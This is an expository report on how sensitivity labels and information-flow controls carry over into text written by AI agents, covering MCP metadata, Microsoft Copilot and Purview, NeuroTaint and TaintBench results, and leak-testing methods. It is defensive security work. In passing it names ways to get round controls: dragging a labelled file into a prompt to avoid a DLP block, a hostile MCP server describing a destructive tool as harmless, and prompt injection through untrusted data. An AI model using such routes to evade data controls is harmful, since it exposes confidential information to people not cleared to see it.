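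A bound label still needs software that can interpret it. Isode (2023), a software vendor, describes a policy file that determines how labels match readers' clearances. The file can list "equivalences", which translate another organisation's labels into local ones. The invented company might translate its law firm's label Privileged into Highly Confidential, with Ana, Ben and Dev as readers. If an administrator mistakenly mapped it to General, everyone could read every document from the firm, even though the signatures would still be valid.

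According to Isode (2026), NATO is moving to make STANAG 4774 labels mandatory. The standards cover how to write and attach a label but not how to compute one, so they won't determine which label a summary should carry.

### Labels in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and results. The protocol has a metadata field, `_meta`, for extra information. In a prototype from June 2026, Microsoft uses this field for labels, each with a path to the part of the message it covers. In simplified form, a search of the company's files might return:

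```
results:
  newsletter:  "The new warehouse opens on 3 June."
  budget:      "Operations has overspent by 4%."

_meta labels:
  $.results.newsletter    readers: all five
  $.results.budget        readers: Ana, Ben, Carla
```

The symbol $ stands for the whole message. A label on one part of the message also applies to everything nested inside that part, so if the budget entry had separate fields for the amount and the date, both would have the same readers as the budget entry. A container with no label of its own takes the combined label of its contents. Here "results" and the whole message have no labels of their own, so Ana, Ben and Carla may read both.

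When a container has an explicit label, the labels of its contents don't carry up to it. In Microsoft's example of a chat message, the whole request is labeled public and untrusted, while the label on the message text lists two readers. A policy that checked only the top label would let anyone receive the text. The Teams channel policy avoids this by checking the label of the message text.

Both requests and results carry labels, so a tool that transforms its input, such as a translator, can pass the input's label on to its output. If the tool reads other sources while it runs, it can add their labels too.

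Programs that don't support labels ignore the extra field and keep working. This makes the scheme easy to introduce, but these programs also drop the label without causing an error. In June, Microsoft planned to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol itself.

### The labelled GitHub server

GitHub, which hosts software projects in public and private repositories, has an MCP server that can label its results. A client turns the labels on with a setting in its requests. The server's documentation on pkg.go.dev gives a rule for each kind of result, including these:

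| Result | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Public | Untrusted |
| File in a private repository | Private | Trusted |
| Issue (a user's report or request) in a private repository | Private | Untrusted |
| List of collaborators on a public repository | Private | Trusted |
| Draft release in a public repository | Private | Trusted |
| Security alert for a public repository | Private | Untrusted |

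The last three rows show why a label can't simply copy the visibility of the place where the data is stored. A public repository contains some information that only its maintainers may see.

GitHub gives the results of a search across several repositories a single label, and marks them all private if any match is private. Its developers decided against labelling each item because the items enter the agent's context together, and the agent can then copy any of them anywhere.

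An empty search result counts as public because it contains no repository data. But if Ben searches the company's private repositories for "Halden" and finds nothing, he learns that they contain no match. Kim and colleagues' stricter rule would make the empty result private, because under that rule a missing file name can reveal information.

The label "private" doesn't list a repository's readers. The client gets the current list from GitHub only when data is about to leave, so it must store which repositories the data came from. If it stored only the word "private" for a text based on two repositories, it couldn't look up who may read both.

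### Clients, the Agent Framework and the gateway

The GitHub server only supplies labels, and another program has to enforce them. These are the other prototypes, with their limits:

| Prototype | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Attaches its context label to each tool call and checks some calls | Experimental, off by default, with policies for selected GitHub tools only |
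| Microsoft Agent Framework module | Labels each piece of content and checks tool calls | Experimental, Python only |
| MCP gateway | Adds labels and policies for servers that have none | Open source, for experiments, with support for selected Microsoft email and Teams tools |

Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, the Agent Framework, has a security module named after Fides that stores a label in the properties of each content item. A developer can set the label on each item or declare the integrity of everything a tool returns. If the developer does neither, the result takes the joined labels of the tool's inputs. Each tool that sends data can have a maximum confidentiality level.

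The module has three of these levels: public, private and user identity. It has no reader lists, so it can't distinguish Carla from Dev. If the company marked both the budget and the memo private, the module would stop an agent from posting them publicly but not from sending the budget to Dev.

The module's default for unlabelled tools has changed. Microsoft's May announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), warned that the module would treat data from these tools as trusted and public. Microsoft's current documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That is correct for integrity but not for confidentiality, because if a developer forgets to label the tool that reads the budget, the overspend still counts as public. A company that handles confidential files should change the default to private.

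The module can also run in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. A company could use this mode to find unlabelled tools and unnecessary refusals before it turns on the checks.

The gateway sits between an agent and ordinary MCP servers. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes the results' labels, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft suggests a shortcut based on MCP tools' optional hints about their behaviour. The client could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, block one that reads from the open web unless its inputs are public, and ask the user about anything destructive. The shortcut depends on accurate hints, and a hostile server could describe a destructive tool as harmless.

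### Changes since June 2026

Microsoft has kept working on the Agent Framework module. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes, lists these changes among others:

| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | 1.20 | Labels from MCP servers take effect before the agent can call newly discovered tools |
| 8 October | 1.21 | Developers get a warning when tools that the agent calls by writing code can't support the checks |
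| 7 November | 1.25 | An invalid tool policy now blocks the call |
| 13 November | 1.26 | Reloaded messages without a record of their label get a cautious one |

The last change deals with the memory problem. When an agent resumes a saved conversation, its old messages re-enter the context, and their labels must come back with them. Version 1.26 also rejects altered or incomplete saved histories. Developers can supply their own function to label messages that other components add to the context, though this feature is experimental too.

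Such components can include a memory store, so before these fixes a developer could have set up the labels correctly and still lost some of them when a conversation was reloaded.

GitHub has also extended its server. Version 1.3.0 of its label package added rules for results such as workflow logs, releases and security alerts.

### Rebuilding a lost label from logs

If the briefing turns up in a file without a label, the company may be able to reconstruct one. This is simplest if a log records every document the model received and a hash of every text it wrote. Software computes the hash of the unlabelled text, finds the matching entry, and joins the labels of the documents listed there. The result is the original label, or an updated one if the sources' labels have changed.

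A model's citations can't replace this log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that influenced it. A label has to cover both. The memo's request not to mention Halden supports nothing in the briefing, so the model wouldn't cite it, but the request may have determined what the model left out.

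The log contains text from the memo, so it should carry at least the memo's label. It also needs protection from editing, because an agent that can edit it could remove the evidence of what it read. Wang and colleagues found that few systems report having logs that reveal tampering.

Digests fail as soon as someone edits the text, and a log of one session doesn't show where an old memory came from. NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, is designed for these cases. It examines an agent's log after the event to find which sources reached which sinks. It is mainly meant to trace untrusted data, but a company could also declare the memo a source.

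Suppose the agent reads the memo on Monday, saves a note about the offer, and uses the note in a report to Carla on Friday. NeuroTaint would trace this as follows:

1. It builds a provenance graph, a record of how data moved between steps. Each tool call is a node, with its arguments, its session and the sources that have reached it. Links between the nodes record which source travelled along them and how certain the connection is.
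2. When the agent saves the note, NeuroTaint stores the source's mark beside it. At the end of the session it writes the whole graph to disk.
3. On Friday it reloads the graph. When the agent retrieves the note, the mark returns and connects the report to Monday's reading of the memo.
4. When the agent sends the report, NeuroTaint compares it with each connected source. It looks for a random code that it added to the source earlier, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. It also compares the report with small pieces of the source, because one relevant sentence hardly affects the similarity score of a long document.
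5. If nothing matches, it tests for an implicit flow by removing the source. A model judge sees the agent's history with a neutral text in place of the source, and predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action.

The last step is a prediction, because the agent doesn't run again, and the judge estimates its own confidence. Like leave-one-out, the method removes one source at a time, so it can miss the influence of a fact that two sources share.

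### Results on TaintBench

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Information from a source should reach or influence a sink in half of the scenarios but not in the rest, although the source and sink may still appear in the same run. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority result. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for their version of Fides.

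The results vary a lot by type of scenario:

| Scenarios with a real flow | Number | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on a decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |

| Scenarios without a flow | Number | False alarms, NeuroTaint | False alarms, Fides |
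|---|---|---|---|
| Source and sink both present | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Text on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Facts the model already knew | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The most worrying result for label recovery is that NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 texts that only shared a topic with the source. The company's documents often share topics, so a report on castings that draws only on the newsletter could appear to come from the memo and get too high a label.

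The audit takes about 0.25 seconds per step of the run, and its alarms are easy to review. When Claude Opus 4.6 examined the 203 flagged scenarios for unsafe actions, it rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. Because it was judging safety rather than whether a flow had happened, it might reject a harmless flow that still affects a label.

### Is the comparison with Fides fair?

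The comparison is unfair to Fides as a defence. Costa and colleagues designed Fides to enforce policies before an agent acts, when there is no finished run to examine, so it has to treat possible influence as real. Many of its 106 false alarms therefore result from this deliberate caution. TaintBench's scoring also does not count Fides's ability to hide data in variables, which is how Fides lets an agent continue safely.

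Fides missed 92 of the 200 real flows and had an F1 of 0.522. Caution doesn't explain the misses, because a checker that flagged every scenario would miss none and have an F1 of 0.67. In the original design, a tool call takes the labels of everything the model has read, so within one session it should cover influence on decisions as well as copied text. The tested version missed 23 of 40 influences on decisions. It also reported nothing in four frameworks, which account for 40 of its misses. Without those four, its F1 would be about 0.58.

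Cai and colleagues say their baseline relies mainly on labelled sources and sinks and known paths between tools. The test therefore seems to measure a simple path checker more than the planner that Costa and colleagues described. Even the gap across sessions isn't inherent in the design, which assigns labels to stored data, so a memory that kept those labels would close most of the gap.

The setup may also have favoured NeuroTaint, which normally required a similarity of 0.60 to report a match in meaning, but 0.95 under the policies for "safe-control" scenarios. If these are the scenarios without a flow, setting the threshold this way reduced false alarms by using information that an auditor wouldn't have in practice.

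The two systems performed almost identically on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, but those label unsafe actions, not flows. Wang and colleagues list both systems as preprints without peer review. They found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from source to final action.

TaintBench results also become harder to interpret as agents improve. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 94% to 55%, apparently because the model often stopped before it reached the sink. The benchmark still counts those scenarios as real flows, so it records some misses where no leak occurred.

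A company that wants to prevent leaks should keep the labels attached and check them before each action. NeuroTaint is more useful for investigating a text whose label has already disappeared. It can suggest which sources to check, but it missed 13 of the 200 real flows, so the company shouldn't label the text General just because NeuroTaint finds no link to the memo.

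## What workplace and data platforms do

Most of the methods described so far are research prototypes. Products use simpler rules, and Microsoft 365 has applied one to some of Copilot's output since early 2024. Copilot uses the labels that administrators set up in Purview, Microsoft's data security software.

### The highest-priority rule

Every label in Purview has a priority number. When Copilot creates content from several files, the new content takes the label with the highest number. Microsoft gives the example of a proposal based on a financial analysis labelled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labelled Confidential. The proposal is labelled Highly Confidential and gets that label's protection settings, such as encryption or a footer.

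If the labels form a single ranking by sensitivity, this rule gives the join of the sources' labels. But administrators set the ranking, and Microsoft says only that a higher number "usually denotes higher sensitivity". If administrators ranked an encrypting label below one that doesn't encrypt, a text based on both would not be encrypted. A source without a label doesn't affect the resulting label.

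Reader lists cause a worse problem. Suppose the company sets up each label to encrypt its files for a fixed group of people:

```
budget     Confidential          priority 2   Ana, Ben, Carla
memo       Highly Confidential   priority 3   Ana, Ben, Dev

briefing   Highly Confidential   priority 3   Ana, Ben, Dev
```

This rule lets Dev read about the overspend. Intersecting the reader lists would have prevented that. Swapping the priorities doesn't help, because Carla could then read about the offer for Halden. The company could create a third label for Ana and Ben alone, but someone would have to apply it by hand, because the rule always picks a label that one of the sources already has.

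This is inferred from the documented rule, not from a reported incident. It is most likely to matter in companies with a label for each department, such as Confidential – Finance and Confidential – Legal, where neither group of readers includes the other. Those companies should avoid combining files with different department labels in one request, or make one person responsible for checking the result.

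### Adding text to a labelled file

Copilot can also add text to a document that already has a label. Microsoft lists the outcomes according to how the existing label got there:

| Existing label | If its priority is lower than the inherited one | If its priority is higher |
|---|---|---|
| A person chose it | Copilot replaces it | It stays |
| Software applied it automatically | Copilot replaces it | It stays |
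| Default from a company policy | Copilot replaces it | It stays |
| Default for a document library | Copilot replaces it | It stays |

All four rows are the same, so the whole table amounts to one line:

```
new label = higher of (existing label, inherited label)
```

The behaviour in the first row is unusual for Microsoft, whose other automatic labelling normally does not replace a label that a person chose. Since April 2026, however, administrators have been able to let automatic policies replace lower labels that people chose for files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file stores.

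The inherited label covers the entire file. If Ben asks Copilot to add one sentence from the budget to a draft of the newsletter, the whole newsletter becomes Confidential, and Dev and Emma can no longer open it because of the encryption described above. The rule does not lower the label if Ben later deletes the sentence.

Ben can lower the inherited label himself. According to Microsoft, a user can always replace an inherited label, or remove it if the company doesn't require every file to have one. Changing the label on an encrypted file takes a particular permission, which the person who applied the encryption has automatically. In Microsoft 365, declassification is therefore mostly the user's decision. That is convenient when the inherited label is too high, but the person who decides is often the one who wants to send the text.

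### Files that Copilot generates

By the time people started asking Copilot to turn whole conversations into documents, Copilot in Word could already draft from a labelled file and keep its label. Files generated from conversations did not inherit labels automatically until the release of 1 July 2026. Copilot now gives a generated file the highest label in the data it refers to.

Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested whether Copilot carries a label into a new document, using invented material about an acquisition. The conversation contained Highly Confidential data, and Copilot turned it into a Word report. Kusenberg never opened the label menu, but Word showed the report as Highly Confidential. One successful trial confirms that the feature exists, but it doesn't show that the feature works for every kind of file and agent.

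The July release also differs from the older feature in what happens when Copilot can't apply the label:

| Situation | What Copilot does |
|---|---|
| Adding text to an item | It leaves the text out |
| Generating a new file | It notifies the user, who should fix the label before sharing or storing the file |

The first response is safer. It applies when the document is read-only, when the user isn't allowed to change an encrypted document's label, or when administrators haven't published the inherited label to that user. Administrators can easily cause the last condition by accident. If the company publishes the Highly Confidential label only to Ana and Dev, Ben may be able to read the memo but not to have Copilot put its contents into a document.

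The second response depends on someone reading the notice. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) recommends generating a low-risk test file from labelled material before encouraging staff to use the feature.

The merged hospital file would still be C3 under either version, because Copilot doesn't reassess the combined contents.

### The label on an answer and the label in a file

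Copilot also displays a label beside its answers in chat. It is easy to confuse this with the label in a file, but only the second is metadata that other software can check:

| What the user sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| A label beside a chat response | Informs the user how sensitive the data was |
| A label in a Word file | Travels with the file and triggers its protection |
| A sentence by Copilot saying "This report is Highly Confidential" | Nothing, because it is only text |

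Kusenberg comments on the last row because Copilot had written that the report kept its classification. Anyone who wants to confirm a label should open the file in Word or look at it in OneDrive.

The display can still help a careful user who copies the answer elsewhere and has to choose a label for it.

Microsoft isn't consistent about which data the displayed label covers. In Copilot Cowork, an assistant for long tasks across several apps, the latest response shows the highest label from the data used "for that Copilot chat", which resembles a context label. For agents in general, Microsoft says the displayed label is the most restrictive among the references used for a response.

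The difference matters for files too, because the references may not include everything that influenced the text. Microsoft's descriptions don't make clear which data counts, so the company shouldn't assume that Copilot's label inheritance provides the basic planner's guarantee.

### Agents, meetings and audio

Companies can build their own agents in Copilot Studio and connect them to collections of files and databases, called knowledge sources. Microsoft's *View sensitivity labels in agent responses (preview)* describes a shield icon on an agent's response that shows the highest label of the content it used. Each cited file also shows its own label, so Ben could see that the label on the shield comes from the memo, not the newsletter. Copilot Studio turns this on by default for supported sources, but the shield again only displays the label.

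Some agents contain copies of files that their makers uploaded. According to Microsoft, this embedded content takes a label based on the most restrictive file, a feature it expected to release in July 2025. If Ben uploaded all three documents, the agent's content would be labeled Highly Confidential even when someone asked only about the warehouse. He could avoid this by building a separate agent from the newsletter alone. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* also tells administrators to check that labels persist when agents process documents and present them again.

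Microsoft (2026) announced in April that recordings, transcripts and meeting notes in Teams could inherit the meeting's label, and it marked the feature as launched in July. The feature works only if an administrator turns it on, the company allows the meeting's label for files as well as meetings, and the organiser has access to the label. Users may be able to override the inherited label, depending on their permissions.

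People often ask Copilot what happened in a meeting they missed. If the transcript has no label, the summary can't inherit one from it.

Copilot can also turn a notebook of sources into a spoken summary, called an audio overview. In October, Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reported that an overview saved to OneDrive will take the most restrictive label among its sources. Audio that stays in the notebook remains unlabelled for now. The same recording about the Halden offer can therefore be labelled Highly Confidential in OneDrive but have no label in the notebook.

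### Documented gaps

Microsoft publishes a list of cases in which Copilot misses a label or can't pass it on. These were its main entries in April 2026:

| Source | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A labelled team, site or workspace | Items inside don't inherit its label |
| Teams chats and meetings | Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect them |
| Data from plugins and connectors to outside systems | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise its labels or encryption |
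| Files from other organisations | Copilot can't use those organisations' labels |
| Meeting invitations | The label covers the text, but not the date, time or recipients |
| Files with permissions that a user chose | Copilot can't pass on the label |
| Encryption that someone applied separately from the label | Copilot can't pass on the protection |

In the last two cases, Copilot won't send the text to the new item, so people lose a feature but the text stays where it is. The other cases are more dangerous because the answer can have too low a label or none. For example, if Ana and Ben discuss the acquisition in a team labelled Highly Confidential, their messages don't carry the team's label, so a summary of them doesn't either.

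Meeting invitations raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If Ana asks which meetings she has on Monday, Copilot can list a meeting with a merger lawyer without showing the invitation's label, because the answer needs only the date and recipients. If she asks about the meeting's agenda, the answer has the invitation's label.

Since April, the Teams gap has narrowed, at least in companies that turn on label inheritance for meeting recordings and transcripts. This feature doesn't help with ordinary chat messages.

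Microsoft's pages also contradict one another. The training unit *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* says that Outlook users choose the label for a message containing Copilot's text, and that Copilot's replies in Teams follow the label of the meeting or chat. The unit is probably out of date on Outlook, since newer pages describe automatic inheritance. Its statement on Teams conflicts with the list of gaps. An administrator should rely on how the company's own apps behave rather than on a single page.

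### An agent that checks only one person's rights

Channel Agent answers questions inside a Teams channel, using the channel's files, messages and meetings. It displays the highest-priority label among its sources, and new content inherits that label. But before it summarises a file, it checks permissions only for the person who asked.

Suppose Ben and Emma are in the same channel, and Ben asks Channel Agent there about travel. Because Ben has permission to read the budget, the agent can summarise it for everyone in the channel, including people who lack that permission. The agent warns Ben about this risk first, and administrators can turn it off. Once the answer is posted, its label shows Emma that it is confidential but doesn't stop her from reading it.

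The other protections are also weaker in Channel Agent. As of April, a data loss prevention policy couldn't stop it from summarising labelled files, and companies couldn't prevent users from copying its answers. It also didn't apply information barriers, which are rules that keep groups such as traders and merger advisers from communicating. A company that relies on reader lists should turn Channel Agent off in any channel whose members have different access to the files.

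### Blocking the input

Label inheritance applies a source document's label to what Copilot writes from it. Other controls stop Copilot from using the document at all. A company needs to know which kind it has, because a Highly Confidential label on a memo doesn't by itself keep the memo out of Copilot's answers.

Copilot will summarise an encrypted file only for a user who has the right to copy from it, which Microsoft calls EXTRACT. A person who can only view the file gets a link to it instead. Recipients of an encrypted email have this right if the email is marked Encrypt-Only, but not if it is marked Do Not Forward. Whoever applied the encryption always has the right, so Dev could still ask Copilot to summarise a memo he had encrypted himself.

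The check has exceptions. Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser can use encrypted content from the open tab even if the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the company runs data loss prevention in Edge. Copilot Chat can miss a restriction that a user added separately from the label, for example to a document labelled General.

Data loss prevention policies work differently, because they can keep a file from Copilot even if the user has every right to read and copy it. Administrators choose the labels, and Copilot then leaves files and emails with those labels out of its answers. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, compares such policies with the alternatives. The main differences are:

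| Control | Where it stops Copilot | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without EXTRACT | Wherever Copilot checks the right | Nobody with view-only access can copy the text |
| Double Key Encryption, for which the company keeps one of two keys | Everywhere | The company has to run a key service |
| Data loss prevention policy | In Copilot, for the chosen labels | None outside Copilot |
| A label setting called BlockContentAnalysisServices | In Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | Text predictions and label recommendations stop working |

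The last control leaves the content available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. It is also easy to overlook. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* explains that the ordinary label editor doesn't show it and that administrators can set it only with PowerShell, a command-line tool.

For the Friday briefing, a data loss prevention policy on Highly Confidential files would have the same effect as filtering the documents before the model reads them:

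```
policy off:   newsletter, budget, memo   → Highly Confidential
policy on:    newsletter, budget         → Confidential
```

Carla could then read the briefing, but Ana and Ben would have to write the part about Halden themselves. A company that wants Copilot to help with its most sensitive work has to rely on inheritance instead of this policy.

### How far the block reaches

Microsoft introduced these policies in November 2024 and made them generally available in July 2025. At first they didn't cover labelled files on a user's own computer, because Copilot's service found a file's label by looking up its SharePoint or OneDrive address, which local files don't have. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes a change that lets Word, Excel and PowerPoint pass the label to the service directly. Microsoft (2026) marked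 this change as launched in July.

By November the policies also covered Cowork, according to Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a specialist's blog. They can also block prompts that contain sensitive data such as card numbers, or keep Copilot from using web search for those prompts. A preview feature from June lets companies exclude emails from outside senders. This condition is meant to protect integrity by keeping prompt injections away from Copilot.

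*Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026) reports that files users upload or link in a prompt were still not scanned on 1 December, although Microsoft has announced a preview of this scanning. Ben could therefore drag the memo into a prompt and get around a policy that would have blocked it in a search. The block can also fail, as it did for some confidential emails in January 2026.

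Because the policies depend on labels, they miss sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans a control for Cowork that would exclude unlabelled files and emails that software has already classified as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

A blocked file can still appear in an answer as a link. This reveals little to the user, who is allowed to open the file anyway, but a title like "Offer for Halden" gives away the secret if the user forwards the answer. Copilot may also add a notice that company policy excluded some relevant content. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes a recent change that lets administrators choose where the link in that notice leads, for example to the company's own explanation. Ben should delete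 the notice before he sends the answer to Emma, since she could infer from it that a restricted document is relevant to the subject.

### Platforms that follow data through tables

Data platforms run the queries that turn old tables into new ones, so they can log each new table's lineage, meaning the data it came from. Microsoft's Power BI, which makes charts and reports from company data, passes labels along this lineage. Microsoft's *Summary and resources* describes labels moving from a semantic model, the organised data behind a report, to reports and dashboards, and then to the Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that people export.

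Snowflake, a database service, uses tags instead of ranked labels. In 2025, an administrator could set a tag on a table or column to pass automatically to tables and views built from it. The administrator could also decide what happened when two sources had different values for the same tag, either by ranking the permitted values so that one took precedence or by specifying a fixed value for conflicts. Without either setting, the new table got the value CONFLICT.

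Nobody will mistake an explicit conflict value for a real decision. But a rule that hides data only when the tag is "highly confidential" won't hide data tagged CONFLICT, so the company should treat CONFLICT as the most restrictive value.

Palantir's Foundry, a platform for combining an organisation's data, handles different groups of readers better than a priority number can. Its markings work like Denning's sets of record types. A person needs access to every marking on a dataset, and a dataset built from several others takes all of their markings:

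```
budget data     {Budget}
memo data       {Acquisition}
combined data   {Budget, Acquisition}
```

If Carla has access only to the first marking and Dev only to the second, neither can open the combined data, while Ana and Ben can. Microsoft's rule does not produce this result. In the 2025 design, a developer could also stop a marking from passing through a particular step, but only if someone with authority over that marking approved the change. A named person therefore declassifies the data at a fixed step, which is stricter than letting any user pick a lower label.

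Both designs track data without examining its wording. If a language model writes summaries into a new column as one step of a pipeline, the platform should treat that column like any other output, though a company would need to test this with its own pipeline. The platform stops tracking lineage when someone copies a summary into an email. Microsoft's label inheritance, by contrast, covers free text that Copilot puts in documents and emails.

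Purview works with some other platforms, but mostly to report on them. In March 2026, Microsoft used partners' software to add information to Purview about data in Google Cloud, Snowflake and Databricks. In May it previewed a connector that shows administrators how employees use Claude. Another Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud Apps, can label files stored in services such as Box. These tools don't determine which label Gemini in Google Workspace, Box's own AI features or a model running in Databricks gives to new text. A company that uses those products should ask each vendor whether new text gets a stored label, how the product labels text drawn from several sources, and who can lower that label.

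### Comparison

The first seven rows cover text or speech from meetings and models. The last three cover tables and the files made from them.

| Product | Unit labelled | Combining rule | Override | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook | The document or email that receives the text | Highest priority | The user can change the label | Doesn't intersect reader lists; misses labels on Teams chats and outside data |
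| Files generated by Copilot, since July 2026 | The new file | Highest label in the data referred to | The user can change the label | Only a notice if Copilot can't apply a label |
| Copilot Cowork | New documents and emails; responses show a label | Highest priority | The user can change the label | Doesn't pass on encryption that has no label |
| Copilot Studio agents | The response and each citation, for display only | Highest label of the content used | None, since it is a display | The label isn't stored with copied text |
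| Channel Agent | New content; answers show a label | Highest priority | Not documented separately | Checks only the asker's rights |
| Teams recordings, transcripts and notes | Each file | The meeting's label | Depends on the user's permissions | Off by default; doesn't cover chat |
| Audio overviews | Audio saved to OneDrive | Most restrictive source label | Not documented separately | Audio kept in a notebook is unlabelled |
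| Power BI | Reports, dashboards and exported files | Follows the semantic model | Not documented separately | Follows data, not text in a chat |
| Snowflake, as of 2025 | Tables, views and columns | The administrator's ranking or fixed value, otherwise CONFLICT | Administrators change tags | Stops when text leaves the database |
| Palantir Foundry, as of 2025 | Datasets | All the sources' markings together | Approved removal at one step | Stops when text leaves the platform |

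## Testing whether labels survive

A company has to test a product to find out what it does with labels, because the vendor's documentation only describes what it should do. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled Confidential at companies that had set a data loss prevention policy to keep such emails out of its answers. A company could probably have found the fault by planting one labelled test email in the right folder.

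### The Copilot fault of January 2026

Microsoft tracked the fault as advisory CW1226324. This timeline combines accounts from two news sites, The Stack and TechInformed, with Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the fault |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues the advisory, and starts deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault |
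| About 10 February | Microsoft dates the fault back to 21 January and says the fix is still rolling out |
| Mid-February | The news site BleepingComputer brings the fault to wider attention |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
| 20 February | The fix has reached most affected customers |

The advisory blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders seem to have been unaffected. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that users had written the emails themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. But the fault still gave users summaries that their company had decided Copilot shouldn't write, and they could have pasted them anywhere.

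Microsoft didn't disclose when the defect first appeared, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. It is also unclear what happened on 21 January, the first date in the timeline. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros says customers first reported the defect that day, while The Stack says it could instead be the date of an update that broke the policy. The advisory also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service, which said the fault had not exposed patient information, according to TahawulTech.

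The control that failed was the block on the input, not label inheritance. The emails still had their labels, and the policy should have kept their contents out of the answer. A company that tested only the labels on new documents would have missed this fault, so it needs to test the input block too.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes a suitable test. Its author sent an email labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. The test passed because the fix had already reached the author's company. Before the fix it should have failed, because the fault affected Sent Items, where sent emails are stored. A company that ran this test every day, with a labelled draft as well, could have found the fault by 21 January, 13 days before the advisory. It could also have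 used the test to find out when the fix arrived.

### Documents with planted facts

The company should test with synthetic documents, so that a failure doesn't leak a real secret. The documents' owners should decide the correct label for each output before anyone runs the test, because a tester who decides afterwards may accept whatever label the software chose. Judgements of sensitivity vary. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model and a person each rated the sensitivity of 60 tasks as low, medium or high, and they agreed on only 36. A review of the 24 disagreements found the person right in 17, the model right in 6 and one case ambiguous.

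Each document needs a fact that a model couldn't guess. A false memo might state that the company will offer $37.4 million for Velmark, an invented supplier. If that price appears in an output, it must have come from the memo.

Random codes are easier for software to find. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) ends each code with six random characters. There are about 2.2 billion possible endings, so a leaked code identifies the test it came from. Software then searches nine output channels for the code. However, every code begins with the word CANARY, which is more conspicuous than an odd price in an ordinary sentence, and a capable model might recognise it as a test.

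A code can also disappear when a model paraphrases the document. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore puts a code in each secret's metadata and distinctive prose in its content. Each agent searches for the prose, and the software checks whether that agent was allowed to see the record.

A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a planted fact, so neither method works for it. The company can instead test for noninterference by running the model several times on each of two versions of the memo, one in which the Velmark offer goes ahead and one in which it doesn't. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses a similar pair, with a secret marker in only one version.

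### The test matrix

A label may survive in one situation and disappear in another, so the tests need to vary these conditions:

| Condition | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Source labels | General, Confidential, Highly Confidential, none, mixed levels, mixed reader lists |
| Number of sources | 1, 2, 20 |
| Operation | Summarise, paraphrase, translate, combine, answer a question |
| Output type | Chat answer, document, email, audio |
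| Where the sources are | SharePoint, OneDrive, a user's computer, Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts |
| Where the output goes | OneDrive, notebook, mailbox |
| Application | Copilot Chat, Word, Outlook, Teams |

The operations differ in how much of the source they preserve. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) sorts the ways an input can reach a model's output into 25 types. A translation keeps the meaning, a summary compresses it, and a yes-or-no decision or a number keeps only a signal. The company should include at least one operation of each kind in its tests.

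The output type matters because longer texts give a model more room to reveal information. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on website tasks that came with irrelevant private facts. At least one model leaked such a fact in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Where the output is stored matters too, since a Copilot audio overview gets a label in OneDrive but not in a notebook.

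The table allows almost 26,000 combinations, though some are impossible. A common shortcut in software testing is to choose tests so that every pair of values occurs in at least one test. This takes at least 36 tests, because each of the six kinds of source label has to be tested with each of the six source locations.

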